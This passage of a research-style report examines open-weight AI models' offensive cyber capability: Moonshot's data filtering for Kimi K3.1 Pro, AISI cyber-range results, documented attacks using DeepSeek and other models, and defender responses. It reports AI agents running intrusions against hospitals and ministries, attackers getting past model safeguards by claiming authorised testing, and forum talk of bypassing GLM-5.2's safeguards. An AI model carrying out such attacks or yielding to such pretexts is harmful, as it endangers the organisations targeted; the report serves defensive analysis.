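Still, removing the data may have changed which open-weight model was best at building exploits. By Moonshot's figures, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but the released version did not. This supports the method by the standard of marginal risk, although the three scores are so close that their order could easily be due to chance.

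### How filtering has worked in biology

The best-known evidence that filtering can protect an open-weight model comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. They flagged suspect documents with a list of keywords, and in some versions a classifier then decided which of those to drop. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

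The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted adversarial fine-tuning for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, where a little further training can bring it out, but a model that was not trained on the material has to learn it first.

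O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt. Filtering therefore does less against an attacker who can give the model a search tool or the right documents.

Two other studies support filtering training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025), removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about such weapons by a third without harming its useful abilities. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that removing individual tokens damaged other abilities less than removing whole documents. They also found that filtering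 became more effective as models grew.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data, while Moonshot filtered only the data for mid-training and reinforcement learning. Kimi K3's initial training had presumably included plenty of public writing about security, and the model could already solve a third of the exploit tasks. The main advantage of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* was resistance to fine-tuning, and there is little reason to expect the same resistance from a model that still has much of the security knowledge.

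Moonshot does not say whether fine-tuning restores the lost skill. It has both versions, so it could test this fairly easily by training the released model on security tasks and counting the steps until its score reached 90.5%. If that took a few hundred steps, removing the security data would be little better than refusal training as a safeguard. An attacker wouldn't need Moonshot's data to do the same, since many hacking challenges are public.

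### Why security is harder to filter

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in specialised papers, and a model trained without them can still write good programs or explain school biology. Security knowledge is not as clearly separate from ordinary programming knowledge, because finding and reproducing a fault is both a routine part of repairing software and the first step in building an exploit.

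The same text can also teach both programming and hacking. When developers publish a fix for a security flaw, the code also shows what the flaw was. Filtering out all such fixes removes some of the best examples of careful programming, but keeping them leaves in material that is useful to attackers. Filtering token by token might help if only a few lines reveal the flaw, but Rathi and Radford did not test it on hacking.

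Hacking is also easier than biology for a model to learn without reading about it. A model can run an attack on a test machine, see at once whether it worked and try again, whereas much of biology needs a laboratory. Reinforcement learning uses the same trial and error, so a model can rediscover techniques it was never shown. A model attacking a program also usually has the code, or at least a copy it can probe. The limit that O'Brien and colleagues found with information in the prompt therefore usually applies in hacking.

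Removing security data may also make a model less useful to defenders. Few users need a model to know about biological weapons, but many companies want one that can find flaws in their own code. Moonshot's comparison covers only exploits, so it doesn't show whether the removal also made the model worse at finding and repairing flaws.

### Moonshot's three-month rule

Moonshot also gave a rule for when weights are safe enough to publish. According to Maier, the company doesn't want open weights to extend the overall frontier of hacking ability, and it says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It argues that the ability should spread gradually and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

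The rule is more specific than anything Z.ai published in August, because it contains a number and a comparison that could in principle stop a release. But Moonshot's evidence that it met the rule is a score on its own unpublished test, run by its own staff. Outsiders can't repeat the test, check whether the closed models had a good harness, or see how Moonshot dealt with refusals. If safeguards made a closed model refuse some tasks, its score would be lower, and the requirement to stay behind it would be stricter than it seems.

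Three months is also shorter than the lags testers had measured. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, and GLM-5.3 took about 4.7 months to come close to Mythos Preview on exploits. A three-month rule would not have delayed any of those releases. It would start to matter only if an open-weight developer cut the lag to less than three months.

The rule also has the "boiling frog" problem of marginal risk, because each time closed models improve, it allows the release of more dangerous weights. The word "public" also covers very different kinds of access. A closed model may have been on sale for three months with filters that block attacks, so its customers could never use its full hacking ability. Publishing weights of similar strength gives everyone that ability without the filters, even though it doesn't advance the frontier.

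### AISI's test in December

AISI published an independent test on December 8, 34 days after the deadline for the weights. It compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which AISI chose to represent the best closed models of June 2026. AISI ran the test on three new cyber ranges it had built to be harder than The Last Ones.

AISI doesn't seem to have run its own copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the weights were public by the time it reported. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that AISI used the model as released, through an API, but does not say whether the API belonged to Moonshot or to another company hosting the weights. The result is therefore strong evidence about the model people could use online, but the downloaded files need a separate check for differences in precision or settings. For the comparison, AISI switched off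 Mythos 5's safeguards.

Both models had the same harness and the tools of Kali Linux, a standard collection of security software, but no internet access. Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens, twice the limit on The Last Ones.

Doing Life is a small corporate network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and the machines cryptographically sign their traffic to make tampering harder. The model starts inside the network and has to complete a 23-step attack. On average, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

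In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with no login details, so this version tests the first break-in, which The Last Ones left out. Its only target at first is a website the designers deliberately made vulnerable. The machines behind the website have up-to-date software, and user accounts have fewer privileges.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
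| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 attempts | none (best attempt reached step 21 of 23) |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |

Kimi K3.1 Pro did slightly better on both versions of Doing Life, but ten attempts are too few to separate models this close together, so AISI's description of them as comparable is about as strong a claim as the results support. Both models got around the antivirus software, which is new evidence because The Last Ones had none.

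Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't need to jailbreak or modify it. Removing security data from training did not make the model more likely to refuse to carry out attacks. There was no particular reason to expect that it would, since skill and refusals come from different parts of training. The published model was somewhat worse at hacking but had no effective refusals.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42, which appears to cover only the runs that worked. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 per success on Doing Life (10 × $42 / 3) and $420 on the advanced version. Failed runs may have cost more, since a stuck model can use up its whole token budget, but the amounts would still be small for a criminal group.

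These ranges are closer to real networks than The Last Ones, but not by as much as the added defences suggest. Nobody watched for intruders or responded to them, and setting off alerts carried no penalty for the models. Both versions of Doing Life contained a planted route to the goal, and none of the three ranges included cloud services, which many companies depend on. AISI also didn't test exploit development, the skill that Moonshot had measured and tried to reduce.

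### Zero Energy and the GPT-6 Astra results

Zero Energy addresses the objection about planted routes because its builders knew of no way to break in, so a model that succeeds has to find a route they missed. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many of the practices that experts recommend.

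One week before the Kimi results, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two closed OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the safeguards on all three models, so the versions available to customers would have been more restricted.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested an early version of the model from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI released it. The early version succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429.

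As well as using known tools, the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired tools when they needed to. AISI hadn't seen this on its ranges before. It said the results supported OpenAI's judgment that both models had reached "Critical" in hacking, the level above High in the company's safety rules. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

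Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all 12 of its attempts at the same range. It could still succeed occasionally, since a model with a true success rate of 22% would fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. The same calculation puts GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate at 78% or more, so even this small number of runs shows a large difference between the two models.

Faisal reports AISI's conclusion that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 can compromise a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. That conclusion is reasonable for the budget and harness AISI used, but an attacker could instead look for a company whose network resembles Doing Life.

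### The lag, counted from two dates

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, most likely on Tuesday, June 9, judging by an article that Epoch AI published that week. The lag is longer if it runs to the day people could download Kimi K3.1 Pro than if it runs to the day they could use it online. If the weights came out on Moonshot's deadline of November 4, the two figures are:

October 23 − June 9 = 136 days, or 4.5 months

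November 4 − June 9 = 148 days, or 4.9 months

AISI gives October as the model's release date, and the lag is about four and a half months by Faisal's account. The longer figure is better for judging misuse, but here the two figures differ by only 12 days, and both are within AISI's July range of four to seven months.

AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". On cyber ranges alone it may have shrunk, since in July AISI had found GLM-5.2 just under seven months behind on The Last Ones. But the December figure depends on a comparison with a single closed model. Epoch AI called Mythos 5 only a modest improvement on April's Mythos Preview in hacking benchmarks, so the earlier model might have done about as well on Doing Life. If so, the lag to the weights release would be 211 days, or 6.9 months, with no sign of shrinking. AISI could settle this by running Mythos Preview on the new ranges.

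Open-weight models had therefore repeated most or all of the spring's jump in network attack capability within about the usual time. AISI had been unwilling to predict this in July. Open-weight models still trailed the GPT-6 Astra models, and the NCSC expected them to catch up in 2027.

### Whether the release fits Moonshot's rule

AISI's results fit the broader part of Moonshot's rule. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not extend the frontier, because GPT-6 Astra could already do much more, and the closed model that Kimi matched was about five months old when Kimi's weights came out.

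The narrower claim, that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, is more doubtful. On November 4, that meant models released by August 4. Mythos 5 was old enough, but Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on AISI's ranges. GPT-6 Astra was clearly stronger but probably too new to count, since Z.ai's mid-August comparison still used GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's entry. GPT-5.6 Sol might be ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Doing Life, but AISI's account of Zero Energy doesn't show which is stronger, because both models failed there.

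Mythos 5 is also an awkward example of a public model, because Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. Martin notes that in June the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using it. Fable 5, the version ordinary customers could use, has safeguards against hacking. Five months later, anyone in the world could download a model that performed similarly on AISI's ranges and use it without having to get past refusals.

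AISI's results do not directly contradict Moonshot's figures. Moonshot measured exploits and AISI measured attacks on networks, and a model can trail others on one while matching them on the other. AISI's results also do not show whether removing the security data worked. Testing that would require running the unfiltered version on the same ranges, and Moonshot has not published that version.

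## How attackers have used open-weight models since 2025

By late 2026, investigators had documented only a few attacks in which attackers used an open-weight model for part of the work. The models mostly sped up familiar methods. Where investigators could tell how the attackers ran the model, they found it was hosted on someone else's servers rather than downloaded.

### Hardware and running costs

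Like Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 is too large for an ordinary computer. The memory needed just to hold a model's weights is roughly

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

GLM-5.3's roughly 753 billion parameters take up about 1,500 GB at 16 bits each, which would fill the memory of 19 H100 processors. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), an article from a small German technology site, lists compressed versions of 801, 467 and 217 GB. A desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, which costs a little over €10,000, could just about load the 467 GB version. The 217 GB version loses a good deal of quality, so GLM-5.3's published hacking scores may overstate what someone could do with that version.

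Attackers can rent a server instead of buying hardware and load the weights themselves, and the company that owns the server usually won't see what the model writes. They can also pay a company that already hosts the model, which is simpler and usually cheaper, but that company can monitor requests and close accounts. KIberblick argues that anyone able to afford the hardware could already have spent $20 on hosted access, so publishing GLM-5.3 lowered the barrier less than the headlines suggested. That is probably right about cost, but a private copy mainly offers an attacker secrecy and a model that no provider can switch off.

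At the prices AISI used in July 2026, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range, whether or not the attack succeeded, cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which is fairer because the models didn't all get equally far on the range:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
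|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 |

On tasks it could solve reliably, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5's results at about 1/45 of the cost. Stronger models cost more to run, but not prohibitively more. Martin estimates that a successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's December tests cost about $42.

### Skill and access

A cheap model is of little use to an attacker who can't get into a target's network, and most of AISI's ranges leave out the step of getting in. In the documented cases, attackers often got in through known flaws the victims hadn't fixed, or through other basic security failures. A model can help attackers search the internet for such openings, but older scanning tools can do this too.

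Attackers may need less technical skill than expected. The security company CrowdStrike studied four groups that used AI agents in 2026, two with sophisticated harnesses and two with simple ones. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that the groups with simple harnesses still broke into numerous organisations. CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to running such attacks at scale was the token budget, not the difficulty of building the software.

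This is consistent with AISI's prices. Tokens for one attack are cheap, but an attacker who targets hundreds of organisations at once also pays for all the failed attempts, so the difference between $1.19 and $85 per run matters.

### From LameHug to the first agents

On July 10, 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, identified emails to government officials that contained a data-stealing program disguised as a ministry document. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the program sent written task descriptions to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Wei and colleagues had also tested, to get commands for the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked the program with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian hacking group. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, calls the program the first known malware to query language models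 as part of an attack.

The model added little to LameHug. It wrote commands for surveying the computer and collecting data, but the task descriptions were fixed in the program, so the malware's developers could have included ready-made commands instead. LameHug also reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have blocked its access.

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to write its scripts. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, so it is evidence that the design can work, but not that criminals had adopted it.

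In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker had used commercial AI services to help compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages. Amazon didn't name the AI models, so this case provides little evidence about how attackers use open-weight models.

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave a much more detailed account of an attacker based in Zhuhai, China. The attacker connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source harness and gave it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. In a session on May 7, the agent tried one known flaw, judged that it wouldn't work on the available targets, compared ten families of software and switched to targeting a more widely used product.

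The agent had a list of 25,209 systems in China that ran this product. It sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack required a public form, but all the forms the agent found required a login. It then scanned more than 50 other systems without success. Working manually, the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems.

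Unit 42 considers the agent's failure narrow, because it might have succeeded against less carefully configured targets. Unit 42 also credits the agent with doing hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That seems generous, since an ordinary script could check the versions of 40 systems. The agent's switch from a poor approach to another is better evidence of what the model added.

The attacker had also tried Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 infers that such controls probably pushed the attacker towards DeepSeek. But the attacker used DeepSeek's own API, so DeepSeek could have refused requests or closed the account too. The attacker was drawn to a permissive service, which a developer can offer whether or not it publishes the weights. The attacker had also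 set up GLM and Kimi models but barely used them.

### DeepSeek in larger campaigns

The four hacking groups CrowdStrike described were active between May and August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a WIRED article. One group compromised at least 15 health-care organisations in Argentina using DeepSeek V4 Pro and two closed Claude models. A Claude Code agent directed the attacks and a second agent carried them out, but it is unclear from this account which steps used DeepSeek V4 Pro. Another group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia, relying mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 and also using a DeepSeek model.

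Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said the four groups used no new exploits. They took advantage of preventable security problems at a speed and volume that would have been hard to manage by hand. They almost always used older models. All four got past the safeguards of the models they used, often by claiming to be doing authorised testing. Claude's safeguards didn't stop them either, which weakens the argument that attackers need open weights, at least for attacks of this kind.

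In August, the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 described more uses of DeepSeek. In *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated article published by NDTV, TeamT5 says it obtained scripts and logs from hackers affiliated with the Chinese government. One group used DeepSeek to write exploit code. Another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains, and a third used a model that was "likely DeepSeek" to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. TeamT5 said DeepSeek was popular because it was cheap and reasonably capable and had weak safeguards. It had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

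TeamT5 also says state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. The article doesn't explain how TeamT5 counted the attacks or ruled out other causes, such as more staff or new orders, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the models contributed.

The largest documented campaign began on October 17, and CrowdStrike attributes it to VAPOR PANDA, a group it links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how the group used DeepSeek and another commercial language model with ARTEX, an open-source system of AI agents for security testing. The group targeted more than 200 organisations over 11 days. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American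 countries. It adds that neither CrowdStrike nor the news report Bot Mutiny drew on cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

A person directed the campaign while the agents shared information and changed course when something blocked them. The agents also avoided machines with software that detects intruders, a precaution that AISI's ranges don't reward. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone in one intrusion. In July, AISI's price for a range run of 100 million tokens was $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $85 with Opus 4.6. At those rates, the planning tokens for that intrusion would cost about $17 and $1,190 respectively. If all 200 targets had needed as much planning, which is unlikely, the totals would have been about $3,300 and $238,000. CrowdStrike didn't publish what the group spent, but a cheap model makes a campaign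 this broad easier to afford.

### Claims that don't identify an attack

Some widely quoted figures are evidence of interest in unrestricted models, but not of attacks using them. Alger (2026) reports that the security company ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored". People downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. But many people want such models for fiction, private conversation or legitimate security work, and one person can download a model repeatedly.

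Meyers told SiliconANGLE that CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 attackers using AI agents in 30 days, more than in the whole preceding year. This suggests rapid growth, though part of the increase may come from CrowdStrike looking harder, and the figure doesn't separate open-weight models from closed ones. Axios reported in August that the security company Dream had found "open-source AI agents" in an attack on Taiwan's government, but an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so that description alone doesn't show that the attackers used an open-weight model.

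### How soon after release

The few cases with a named model allow a rough estimate of how quickly people find hostile uses for new weights:

| Open-weight model | Weights release | What followed | Kind of evidence | Time after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B | November 2024 | LameHug | attack | 8 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | PromptLock | research prototype | 3 weeks |
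| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | break-ins at Argentine health-care organisations | attack | about 4 months at most |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | talk of misuse on Russian-language forums | security company's observation | 9 days at most |

A consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that the forum discussions were about how easily GLM-5.2's safeguards could be bypassed (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The discussions show that potential attackers noticed the model almost immediately, but they may never lead to an attack. The times for LameHug and DeepSeek V4 Pro are upper limits, because each ends at a case that investigators happened to find, and other attackers may have used the same model earlier.

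None of these investigations identified a successful attack with a GLM or Kimi model. There had also been little time to find one involving GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. The CrowdStrike findings came out about two months after the four groups' last reported activity, and a similar delay after Kimi K3.1 Pro's November release would run into 2027.

### Why investigators miss privately run models

The developer of a closed model can search its own records for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the Claude model families involved. Moonshot AI and Z.ai have no such records for copies of their open-weight models that other people run. Public evidence will therefore contain more attacks with closed models even if attackers use open-weight and closed models equally often.

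That bias makes Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) harder to interpret. It reports a study by Cisco's Talos security team, which found that hackers mostly used closed models. Talos studied files that hackers had accidentally left online, including records from tools such as Claude Code and Codex, so it didn't rely on what closed developers chose to disclose. But those hackers were careless, and hackers who set up a private model may be more careful and so less likely to appear in the sample.

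Most of the detailed cases came to light because the attackers' systems or files were exposed by mistake. All four groups in CrowdStrike's October study left their systems openly accessible on the web. VAPOR PANDA's control server intermittently exposed its agents' transcripts. In Unit 42's case, the agent exposed the attacker's files when it started a file server in the wrong directory. Without those records, investigators would have seen the break-ins but probably not the models used in them.

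A finished tool usually contains no reliable trace of the model that wrote it. Investigators could identify the model LameHug used because the malware had to contact it while running. If an attacker edits a model's code or uses several models, investigators may be unable to link the program to any of them. Even a record that names DeepSeek may not show which version the attacker used or who hosted it.

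A simple calculation shows how little an absence of cases can prove. If investigators identify the model in a fraction d of attacks, and each attack is independent, the chance that they identify none among n attacks is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If investigators identify one in 100 attacks that use private copies of open-weight models, there is about a 37% chance that 100 such attacks would produce no documented case. Nobody knows the real fraction. It is probably lowest for well-resourced state groups, which can afford the hardware to run a large model and have the most reason to hide their methods.

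## What defenders do before and after a release

Defenders rarely know which model an attacker is using, so they have to plan around release dates and test results. In the months between the release of a closed model and that of an equally capable open-weight model, defenders can find and fix flaws before most attackers have the same ability. In the weeks after the open-weight release, test results can help them decide which systems to update, disconnect or monitor first.

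### The forecast for 2027

In a December 1 blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC says that during 2027 open-weight models will probably become as good at hacking as the best closed models of late 2026. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency based this forecast on AISI work suggesting that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to six months.

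That reasoning implies a date in the first half of 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so with a lag of four to six months, an open-weight model would match it between mid-March and mid-May. GPT-6 Astra, which also solved AISI's hardest range, came out earlier, so an open-weight model could match it sooner. A company that takes "during 2027" to mean December could be more than half a year late.

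The forecast depends on the lag staying roughly the same, which isn't guaranteed. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, warned that it was no longer safe to assume attackers would be many months behind. It noted that researchers had reproduced many of Claude Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering it, so this doesn't show that those models were as good as Mythos. But the lag may be much shorter for some skills than for others.

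### Who gets early access

Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to use the time before open-weight models catch up. Anthropic started it on April 7, 2026, by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners build and maintain software that the internet and other essential infrastructure depend on. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations could join if they met the company's security conditions.

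By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found using Opus 4.6 on an earlier version. Anthropic did not say how many flaws its partners had fixed in total, and it withheld most details of their findings because these could help attackers while users were still exposed.

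Through its trusted access programme, OpenAI gives selected defenders hacking abilities that it withholds from ordinary customers. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest models for security exploits. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many flaws its trusted users found or repaired, so the programme's results are hard to compare with Glasswing's.

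OpenAI also restricts people outside the programme, with stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). But OpenAI can notice repeated attempts and close the account.

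Such programmes favour defenders that a provider already knows or can easily check. Even with 200 members, Glasswing includes very few of the organisations that attackers might target. Most organisations outside it benefit only when a member fixes software they use.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, it had these figures for flaws of high or critical severity:

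| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports were sent unchecked, with the maintainers' agreement. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the reported flaws. Anthropic expected more fixes because many reports were recent, and thought it was missing some that projects had made without announcing them. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

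The backlog grew over the following months. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) takes the September figures from Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) provides the November figures. Both counts cover flaws of every severity.

| Count | Early September | November 2 |
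|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Published in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

After Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes in about two months. The partners' head start in building exploits had largely ended, but the list of unrepaired flaws was still growing.

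Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of the 37,966 findings to maintainers, so the ratio of fixes to findings (217 of 37,966, or 0.6%) is an unfair measure of the maintainers' work. Among flaws published in the ledger, the share marked as fixed fell from 7.4% in September to 3% in November, probably partly because maintainers had had little time to fix the thousands of recently added flaws.

A more important objection to VulnCheck's reading, raised by Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, is that the ledger covers only open-source projects. It therefore omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox exceed the ledger's total for all projects. Glasswing has therefore produced far more than 217 fixes, though nobody outside the programme can say how many.

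Some reports also waste the time of maintainers, who have to read them all. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic put its overall rate of true findings at 94.2%. The curl results can't disprove that figure, because they cover only one project and a report can describe a real bug that isn't a security problem.

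VulnCheck had also linked Anthropic to 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but knew of attacks using only two. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may have had little use for them.

### How long a repair takes to reach users

Anthropic wrote in May that high- or critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to repair on average. That average probably covers only completed repairs. If so, it is too low, because it leaves out flaws that had not yet been repaired. Organisations that own their code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models, Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

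Users are protected only after they install the repaired version. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a repair if one is ready sooner, so that users have time to update. A flaw repaired in two weeks would therefore become public about 59 days after its discovery. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Glasswing began. If the partners found a flaw after day 84, the 45-day update period would not have ended before the weights came out, even if the flaw was repaired in two weeks.

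The 45 days are an allowance for users to install the repairs. Anthropic's update doesn't report how long they actually took, so the most important part of the delay is still unknown.

A repair can also fail to reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", where developers have repaired a flaw in a project's main code but not in a version that people use. These gaps used to be very hard to find, but AI has made finding them easy. An attacker who finds one has a description of the flaw, the code that repairs it and a list of vulnerable versions.

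According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which makes secrecy less useful and releasing fixes quickly more important. Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox supports this, since the model built attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Open-source projects could respond by publishing a security fix's code and the updated program at the same time, but that takes staff and testing, which are limited at many projects.

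### Deciding what to protect first

When new weights appear, defenders can't update everything at once. ThaiCERT relays a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, of a "patch wave", in which organisations around the world have to install a large number of security updates at almost the same time. A rough way to set priorities is

risk ≈ chance of reaching the system × chance of having a working exploit × damage

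A new model mainly changes the chance that an attacker has a working exploit. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of reaching a public mail server and a 10% chance of reaching an internal one, and a successful attack on either would do the same damage. Before the release, the chance of a working exploit is 5% for the mail server and 40% for the internal server, so multiplying the two chances gives similar risks (0.045 and 0.04). If the model raises the chances of a working exploit to 50% and 60%, the mail server becomes over seven times as urgent as the internal one (0.45 versus 0.06).

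GLM-5.3's test results affect how soon companies should patch flaws that have a published fix but no known exploit. A busy company might once have left these for the next monthly update, assuming few attackers would bother to write an exploit. Epoch AI's inexpensive Firefox experiment makes that assumption hard to defend for software exposed to the internet.

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) asked organisations to limit what they expose to attack, install updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access to accounts and rehearse their response to a break-in. They acknowledged that this advice wasn't new, but expected AI to transform hacking within months rather than years.

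NCSC New Zealand recommends that an organisation start by listing its systems and noting which are reachable from the internet. The organisation can then decide whether each of those needs to be reachable, and add other protection to the ones that do.

The British NCSC gave more specific advice in December. According to KBY Technologies, the agency put internet-facing systems first and asked organisations to install updates for them "within hours (rather than days)". Its second priority was old systems, which organisations should replace or take offline if they can't scan, update or monitor them. Its third was protecting the rest of the network with measures such as tested backups and stronger logins. The NCSC recommended passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device. Where passkeys aren't possible, it recommended multi-factor authentication, which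 requires a second proof of identity.

Updating within hours is also risky because a bad update can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Disconnecting a system that nobody needs online is often safer, and it protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

### Which controls stopped the models

AISI's ranges test whole networks, so the results are better evidence about combinations of controls than about any single control. Antivirus software failed most clearly, and the other basic controls in Doing Life didn't reliably stop Kimi K3.1 Pro or Claude Mythos 5 either.

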